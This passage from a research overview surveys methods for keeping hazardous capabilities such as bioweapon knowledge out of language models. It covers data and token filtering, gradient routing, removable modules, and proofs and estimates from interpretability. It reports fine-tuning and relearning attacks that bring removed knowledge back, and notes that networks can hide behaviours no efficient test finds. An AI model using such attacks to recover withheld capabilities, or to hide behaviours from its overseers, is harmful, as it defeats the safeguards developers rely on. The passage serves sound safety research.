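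The effect was hard to measure because always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent right on the standard multiple-choice test for this kind of knowledge, which has four options per question. The researchers removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never sees the options together, and they compared the probability it gave to each answer. The filtered models scored at chance on that version. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model, but not as low as the models with circuit breaking. Filtering did not noticeably reduce knowledge unrelated to biology.

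A filter at Anthropic had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed documents that a classifier flagged as harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Accuracy on questions about such weapons fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Performance on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. Adding a second classifier, which had done best on artificial test documents, slightly raised the score on the weapons questions. The researchers suspect this happened because real documents differ from the artificial ones. They left the question of whether a model can relearn the filtered information to future work.

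Companies already filter training data, but outsiders can't tell how well it works. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the pretraining data for its open-weights model. O'Brien and colleagues found several such statements, none with a precise account of what the company had removed or how it had checked the result.

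Filtering also seems to work better for scientific facts than for tendencies such as rudeness. When other groups filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that scientific facts are precise and come from a small part of the corpus, so a model trained without that part doesn't learn them. A model can pick up rudeness from almost any part of the corpus because it requires no precise knowledge.

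### Filtering single tokens

If an article about growing vegetables mentions food poisoning in one sentence, a filter that works on whole documents must either keep that sentence or discard the article. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 learned some French from short French passages in English documents, so such fragments can affect what a model learns. To try to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, they trained a classifier to label individual tokens as medical or not, then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

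The study compared two ways of using the labels. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens as context but is not trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees the original. For the same reduction in medical ability, token filtering reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did.

The largest model with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computation. With document filtering, the factor was about 30. The 7,000 figure is rough, because the models' training computation spans only a factor of about 100, so the estimate seems to require extending the curve below the smallest model. But the effect was also large in other tests. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored around chance. In free answers, they used medical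 words but almost never correctly, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

The results depend heavily on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold compensated for a poor classifier, but it also removed more useful text and weakened the models overall.

### Giving the knowledge its own weights

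A developer may want only some users to have a capability, such as virology for a vaccine laboratory. Filtering the training data would require two training runs, one for the model with the capability and one for the model without it. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, aims to do this in one run by letting the developer decide which data can change which parts of the network (*Gradient Routing*).

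Shilov and colleagues used a later version on a model trained on Wikipedia, reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved parameters. For some of the other articles, the researchers switched these parameters off so that the network learned to work without them. The remaining articles trained the whole network normally. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero.

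The model then predicted biology text worse than filtered models that were equally good at other subjects. Reaching a given level of general knowledge took about 5 or 6 percent more computation than ordinary training. A high loss alone might be misleading, because deleting parameters can make biological words improbable everywhere without erasing what the model knows about them. The researchers corrected for this by refitting a constant for each token before measuring the loss.

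Gradient routing works better than filtering when some of the text is unlabelled. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove its Spanish, leaving a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the removal, the model performed only as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about one million tokens of Spanish. Once the reserved parameters have specialised in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes those parameters, so deleting them removes most of what the model learned from that text.

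Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each of four subjects its own removable module. They trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each module can be switched on or off, so one training run gives 16 versions of the model. Enabling several modules at once did not degrade the abilities they held, and general performance stayed close to that of an ordinary model. The separation was incomplete by design, because the shared part of the network also learned from about half of the specialised batches.

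A model's compute ratio on a subject is the fraction of an ordinary training run that would give the same loss. A model with a ratio of 0.6 on virology predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did after 60 percent of its training. When only half of the training data had labels, the modular model's average ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. When all of the data had labels, the two methods were about equally effective at every model size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

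Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes these results as preliminary and says the company has not applied the method to any Claude model. Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation would last through instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

### How much retraining brings a capability back?

| Study | Model size | Missing subject | Relearning test |
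|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | Tokens needed to match an ordinary model: 13 million after RMU, 85 million after weak filtering, 92 million after strict filtering or gradient routing |
| Roland and colleagues | 800 million | Virology and three others | After 0.5 million tokens, most of the effect of unlearning was gone; modules resisted about as well as filtering |
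| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Compared with RMU, matching an ordinary model took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering, 3 times after loss masking and 13 times after token removal |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biological threats | Filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 305 million tokens |

In all four studies, unlearning or circuit breaking was less robust than methods that act during pretraining, but the size of the difference varied. Document filtering required about seven times as many tokens as RMU on Wikipedia, but only 1.5 times as many in the medical experiment. One likely reason is that a Wikipedia article usually has one subject, whereas web pages mix subjects, so more medical text remains after filtering.

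No removal method can make relearning impossible, because a model that has never read any biology can still learn it. The strictly filtered Wikipedia model caught up after 92 million tokens, about two thirds of the biology in the original corpus. By then the attacker is teaching the model the subject rather than recovering hidden knowledge. Rathi and Radford also found that larger models needed less text to relearn, as a proportion of their pretraining, whichever method had removed the knowledge. This proportion fell fastest for RMU.

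The protection this gives depends on the attacker's resources. The attack by O'Brien and colleagues took only 17 hours on two GPUs, and they admit that its 305 million tokens are not very many in absolute terms. They expect good training text to be the greater obstacle. The harmless dataset and tests they used come from a collection that cost over $200,000 to make, and text with truly dangerous details would be harder to obtain.

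### Why leaving text out may not leave the ability out

A model can sometimes infer a fact that no document in its training data states. In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then identify the unnamed city as Paris. This shows that a filter that checks documents one at a time can miss what they imply together, though it doesn't show that a model could work out how to make a weapon from chemistry textbooks. Rathi and Radford mention this work when they explain why loss masking might be weaker than token removal, since a model that still reads medical tokens may learn something about them even if it is never trained to predict them. In their relearning test, models trained with loss masking caught up about four times faster than models trained with token removal.

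General skills also transfer to topics left out of training. In a smaller experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models on children's stories and left out certain topics. A model trained without any stories about deadlines still reached a compute ratio of 0.65 on them, because predicting them mostly takes ordinary English and knowledge of how stories go. In the experiments with scientific text, the ratio on missing subjects fell as models grew. Roland and colleagues suspect this is because a larger share of what a large model learns about a subject is specific to that subject.

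This is encouraging for virology, which relies on many specialised facts, but less encouraging for skills that share most of their parts with skills developers want the model to have. Anthropic calls this the deeper open problem, because some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly. The experiments here all removed a subject, a language or a story topic, and none tried to produce a model that can repair security flaws but not exploit them.

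A user can also supply the missing material in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested models on them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Models that had also undergone circuit breaking did not, so the two methods complement each other. But every defence failed when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the abstracts. They add that a person with a search engine could find such a passage without the model's help. That is less reassuring if the model can combine many passages or explain them to someone who couldn't follow them alone.

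Finally, some unwanted text always gets past the filter. So far, filtering has become more effective as models have grown, but Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through, or from a few it finds with a search tool.

### Would a different loss make abilities arrive gradually?

Grouped loss would not remove any capability. It aims to make abilities develop at similar rates, so that developers have time to notice a dangerous one. The proposal sorts training examples into groups by the ability they exercise, such as arithmetic or reading a data format, and trains the model to reduce

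L = Σ ℓ_g²,

where ℓ_g is the average loss in group g. Suppose the loss is 3 in arithmetic and 1 in poetry. Lowering the arithmetic loss by 0.1 reduces L by 0.59, but lowering the poetry loss by 0.1 reduces it by only 0.19. Training therefore concentrates on whatever the model does worst, and has little reason to perfect its poems while it still can't multiply.

Somebody has to choose the groups, and a dangerous ability that nobody foresaw would have no group of its own. The author suggests finding groups automatically by looking for examples whose losses change together when the model's parameters change. The right number of groups is an open question. If there are too many, each covers only a trivial task, and if there are too few, a narrow ability could still appear suddenly inside a broad group. The formula also uses the whole loss instead of the excess over what a perfect model would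 have. Poetry is unpredictable even for a perfect model, so it could get more weight than a predictable subject in which the model has much more to learn.

In the comments, one reader objects that the grouping could change what the model learns as well as when it learns it. The reader cites a 2022 study by Chan and colleagues in which transformers learned to pick up new tasks from examples in the prompt only if the training data had certain properties, such as many rare classes and items that appear in bursts. A model trained on evenly balanced groups might reach the same loss or a lower one but lack this ability. Worse, it might acquire the ability quickly once other people fine-tuned it on ordinary data, so a model that seemed safe to release would become much more capable.

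The author accepts much of this and concludes that the strategy is brittle and may reduce performance too much to be practical. Neither the author nor the reader reports an experiment with grouped loss, so the idea that it would smooth out sudden gains is still a conjecture. The reader also calls the prediction of fast relearning a guess.

### Building systems from parts that people understand

*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), from the London AI company Conjecture, makes the more radical proposal that developers should stop training ever larger networks to do everything and instead build systems that follow human reasoning step by step. Such a system should be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". It might still contain neural networks that nobody fully understands, but its builders would use as few as possible and keep track of where they are. The stated goal is "predictably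 boundable systems", whose abilities stay within the human range.

Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes a design in which engineers would break a task into explicit steps, use small models trained for particular steps, and connect them with ordinary software under human supervision. The company claims this is the only architecture it knows of that bounds a system's capabilities. A December 2024 roadmap continued the programme under the name "cognitive software".

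If each part could do only one simple thing, the whole system's capabilities would be easier to see than those of a single large network. But a bound on each part does not necessarily bound the combination. A program that finds chemical recipes and another that orders supplies may each be harmless alone but dangerous together. Any language model inside the system would also bring back the original problem of showing what that model can't do.

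Conjecture's 2023 proposal leaves out most technical details because the company did not want to help competitors racing to build more powerful systems. Neither 2023 text reports an experiment or a measured limit on any system's abilities. Conjecture also concedes that its approach would be slower and would not prevent deliberate misuse. It compares the trade-off to the one between Deep Blue, which required a lot of specialised human work, and AlphaZero, which was simpler in some ways and far stronger.

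### What a failed attack establishes

Filtering and gradient routing have the best evidence of these methods. In experiments, models trained with them do poorly on the targeted subject and need a lot of text to learn it. But Shilov et al. and Roland et al. measured this mainly by the loss on that subject, and a high loss doesn't prove that an ability is absent. Test questions and relearning attacks strengthen the evidence because they check whether the ability appears under other conditions.

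The ability did not return under the attacks that O'Brien and colleagues tried, but each attack covered only the text, settings and amount of training they chose. They say that tests like theirs give only a lower bound on how badly a model could behave in the worst case, and that other attacks would probably bring out more. The results therefore set no upper bound on what the model could do after a longer or better attack. At the speed of their own attack, ten times as much fine-tuning would take about a week on the same two GPUs.

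## Can the inner workings of a network supply the bound that its loss does not?

A failed attack on a filtered model covers only the prompts and training that the attackers tried. A proof could cover every input if it started from what the network computes instead of from samples of its behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out these computations from a network's parameters and activations. A mechanistic bound is a theorem about a particular network that is proved from such an account, for example that the network gives the right answer for at least 95 percent of all possible inputs. Researchers have proved such bounds only for very small networks with simple tasks.

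### A proof about the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each network had about 8,300 parameters and a single attention head, the part of a transformer that sets how much each position contributes to the output. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 percent of sequences.

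Each proof has two parts. The first is a program that takes a network's parameters and returns a number. The second is a mathematical argument that, for any parameters, this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy. Running the program on a network proves a lower bound for that network, and the length of the proof is roughly the number of operations the program needs. A program that always returns zero gives a short but useless proof. One that runs the network on all 16,777,216 sequences gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2^47 operations, and the same approach would never finish for a language model.

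To find something in between, the researchers used what they had learned about the networks. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. The order of the numbers hardly matters. If a sequence contains 40 and 37, the 40 gets about 41 times as much weight as the 37, so it dominates the output.

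One proof relies mainly on how the output combines contributions from the four positions. If a network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on mixtures of them. To cover the sequence 5, 12, 40, 37, the program checks simpler ones such as 5, 5, 40, 37 and 12, 12, 40, 37. Shorter proofs also use the fact that much smaller numbers get very little weight. The program can then group many small numbers together and assume the worst case for the group.

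| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 2^47 | 99.9% | 2^30 |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Also group the small numbers | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |

The last column counts the quantities that someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour fully, given the structure that the proof assumes. Better understanding leaves fewer quantities to measure and so fewer cases to check. The researchers could not find a way to bound the copying step with little computation. They attribute this partly to not understanding how the network's matrices carry out that step. They found tighter guarantees for networks that followed the simple attention rule more closely, even when the proofs were equally long.

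The 95.3 percent guarantee leaves about 790,000 sequences on which the network might be wrong, although it gets nearly all of them right. That is a good result for a proof of general accuracy, but if a behaviour occurs on only a few sequences, those sequences could easily be among the unproven ones.

### How small errors add up

A proof must use the worst case for anything it leaves unexplained. Suppose one part of a network contributes 10 to the right answer for red inputs and 0 for blue ones, while another contributes 0 for red and 10 for blue. The total is always 10, but adding each part's minimum guarantees only 0. Gross and colleagues narrow this gap by moving whatever depends on the shared property, here the colour, into one of the two terms before taking the minimum. Without this step, the guarantee in the last row of the table would be 34.9 percent instead of 70.2.

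Small approximation errors cause a similar problem. If a hundred errors of 0.01 have random signs, their sum is usually around 0.1. A proof must allow for a sum of 1 unless it can rule out that all the errors have the same sign. The weights in the attention head are a product of several matrices. When the researchers approximated each matrix separately, the worst-case error in the product was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the guarantee became trivial. In another part of the network, the same kind of approximation gave a guarantee of 63.3 percent with a carefully chosen error bound and 0.0003 percent with a generic one.

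These networks have only one layer, and in a deep network errors can grow across many layers. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why random errors don't build up in practice. If they are right, even a very good account of a large network might not lead to a useful worst-case proof. They suggest settling for guarantees about the typical case.

### What researchers have proved since

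The networks in the first study lacked the layers of neurons that make up a large part of most transformers. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) extended the method to a layer of 512 neurons in a network that adds two numbers and subtracts 59 if the result is 59 or more. They found that each neuron in effect computes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and the layer adds these areas to approximate an integral. This let them bound the approximation's error without running the layer on every pair of numbers.

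*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two earlier groups had published different explanations of how such networks work, but neither was enough to prove a useful bound. The paper gives a more complete explanation, which was enough to guarantee an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 percent of the networks. Computing the bound was three times faster than checking every input. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a general test of explanations because an inaccurate explanation gives a looser bound or needs a longer proof.

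A more recent method covers larger networks but fewer inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies that a mechanism found for one input also holds for all inputs within a certain distance of that input. The paper applies the method to artificial transformers with up to four layers and to the first layer of GPT-2, where the certified and sampled results differ by 30.2 percentage points. None of these studies comes close to a bound on everything a full-sized language model can do.

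All the proofs about whole networks give lower bounds on accuracy, but ruling out a capability requires an upper bound. The method of Gross and colleagues works for both in principle, because it can use any formally defined score, including how often a network avoids a certain output. But nobody has a formal definition of helping to design a pathogen, or of all the prompts people might write to get such help.

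### Estimating what sampling would miss

Typical-case guarantees could still be useful for rare outputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that a test with far too few samples almost always finds zero occurrences, whether the true probability is 10^(−10) or 10^(−20). Rare outputs matter because language models receive so many requests. An output with a probability of one in a hundred million would occur about ten times in a billion requests. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) attributes part of the problem to training on average loss, which leaves models prone to very bad outputs on a few unusual inputs.

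*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes attaching a second network that recognises catastrophic outputs. Researchers could then use an explanation of how both networks work to estimate how often the second would flag an output, even if nobody has seen it do so.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) shows that something like this is possible for simple networks with random parameters. The method describes the activations by their averages, their correlations and statistics that measure how far they depart from a bell curve. It then calculates from the parameters how each layer changes these statistics, without running the network on any input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, its squared error in estimating the average output was 10 to 100 times smaller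 than that of sampling with the same amount of computation.

The advantage was greater for rare outputs. With as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, the method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30 percent. That many samples would usually have included no such output. But with eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method also has good guarantees only for random networks, and the researchers expect that trained ones will need information about how training shaped the parameters. Even then, the result would be an estimate, which could be too low if it left out an important mechanism.

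### Interpretability tools depend on loss too

Many researchers who study language models look for structure in the activations instead of attempting proofs. Single neurons are hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the activations at one point in a model as a sum of a few features from a very large collection. Ideally, each feature has a recognisable meaning, such as legal language or the names of cities.

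To measure how much the autoencoder leaves out, researchers replace the model's activations with the autoencoder's output and compute the loss on ordinary text. Suppose the loss is normally 2 nats, rises to 12 when they set the activations to zero, and is 2.1 with the autoencoder in place. The autoencoder has then "recovered" 9.9 of the 10 nats, or 99 percent. Even a poor autoencoder scores well on this measure, because setting the activations to zero damages the model so badly.

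A better comparison is with the computation needed to train a model to the same loss. If the floor is 1.69 nats, as in the Chinchilla law, the autoencoder has raised the excess loss from 0.31 to 0.41 nats. According to that law, a model with the higher loss would need about a sixth of the training computation. The difference is this large because the last tenths of a nat take by far the most computation to remove.

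In 2024, OpenAI researchers reported this measure for an autoencoder with 16 million features that replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4. The resulting loss matched that of a model trained with about 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining computation. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) say they know of no other published method with such a figure, and they report newer figures for their own method.

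### Taking the weights apart

A network's parameters, or weights, carry out its computations, and its activations are the results. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore split the weights themselves into simple pieces. Each piece detects one pattern in the activations it receives and adds one pattern to the layer's output. The pieces must sum to approximately the original weights, and as few as possible should matter for any given token. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) developed earlier versions of the idea, mostly on toy networks.

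The new method decomposes a whole language model, except for the matrices that translate between tokens and activations. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as Chinchilla. The method splits it into nearly 10,000 pieces, of which about 205 matter for a typical token.

The researchers require the output to stay about the same when they remove apparently unimportant pieces, wholly or partly, in many combinations, including some that an optimisation algorithm selects to do as much damage as possible. Removing all these pieces together isn't a sufficient test, because two pieces might each have a large effect but cancel out. A decomposition could even contain a separate piece for every training text that reproduced the model's output on that text alone. It would then fit perfectly without explaining anything about how the model produces its outputs.

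The original model had a loss of 2.71 nats. With all the pieces, the loss was 2.72, which the original model had reached after 82 percent of its training. With only the pieces that mattered for each token, the loss was 2.94, which the original model had reached after 12 percent. With random partial removals, the loss corresponded to 27 percent. These figures look similar to or better than the one for GPT-4, and they cover all the layers instead of one, but the models are too different for a close comparison.

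The decomposition matched the original model less closely when the algorithm had more time to find damaging combinations. The KL divergence from the original model's output rose from 0.83 after 20 steps of searching to 40.2 after 320. Pieces that seem unimportant can therefore change the output drastically in the wrong combination. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a good decomposition should withstand every such attack, because an attacker can combine the random noise of parts that normally do almost nothing into a large effect. But they expect that much better results are possible.

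They also edited one piece by hand, which changed the model's predictions of emoticons as they intended. This is a small example of choosing what a network does by changing its mechanism. They hope that understanding parameters will eventually let people design "whole minds" with more of the qualities they want and fewer of the others. For narrower purposes, they suggest decomposing a model only on text about one subject, which should take fewer resources but would not reveal everything the model can do.

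### What the unexplained part could contain

An account that reproduces most of a model's predictions can still leave out a rare capability. The gap between 2.71 and 2.94 nats is 46,000 times the effect of the skill in the earlier example, which matters on one token in a million, so nobody could tell from the overall loss whether the 205 pieces per token include such a skill.

Researchers can get a better answer by measuring the loss on text that requires the skill. If the simplified model does as well on this text as the original, the account probably includes the mechanism. If it does much worse, the account is missing something important. This test works only for capabilities that somebody already suspects.

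People may also fail to recognise a mechanism. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of a small transformer that learned modular addition, the same kind of task that Yip and colleagues studied. It used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. Someone checking whether the network carried digits, as people do, would have found nothing and might have wrongly concluded that it couldn't add.

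The review by Sharkey and colleagues lists two open problems that bear directly on capabilities: predicting how a model will behave in new situations, and predicting which capabilities will arise during training or fine-tuning. To solve the second, a developer needs a description of the finished network and also needs to know how further training would change it. Bushnaq and colleagues propose describing each training step by the pieces it strengthens, weakens or creates, but they have not yet tried this.

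Both face more basic problems. To explain a network, researchers have to split it into parts, describe what each part does and check the descriptions. Sharkey and colleagues say that current methods for splitting a network into parts lack solid theoretical foundations.

### Is partial understanding enough?

One view is that developers must understand a network completely before they can rule out a capability. Finding a mechanism for a skill shows that the network has it, but failing to find one doesn't show that the skill is absent, because the mechanism could be in a part that nobody has explained. Yip and colleagues warn that unexplained layers of neurons leave much freedom in an interpretation, which weakens any guarantee and makes unusual behaviour harder to detect. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, networks can also have hidden behaviours that no efficient test can find.

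The opposite view is that developers can make good decisions with partial understanding and tests. They don't need a proof that covers every possible change to a network to make a few particular changes. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly suggest judging a decomposition by whether it is reliable for the edits and inputs people care about. For example, a developer might find the parts of a model that hold its knowledge of pathogens, or use gradient routing to decide in advance where that knowledge will be stored. If the model fails questions about pathogens after the developer removes those parts, and relearns the subject as slowly as a model that never saw it, each result makes the others more convincing.

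The first view is right that partial understanding can't rule out a capability, and partial understanding is the best currently available for language models. The second view is more useful for most decisions, because developers seldom have proof of anything else about their models either. How much evidence they need depends partly on whether they could correct a mistake. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it and withdraw it if an unexpected ability appears. If the company publishes the parameters, it can't take them back, and anyone can fine-tune them into a network the company never analyzed.
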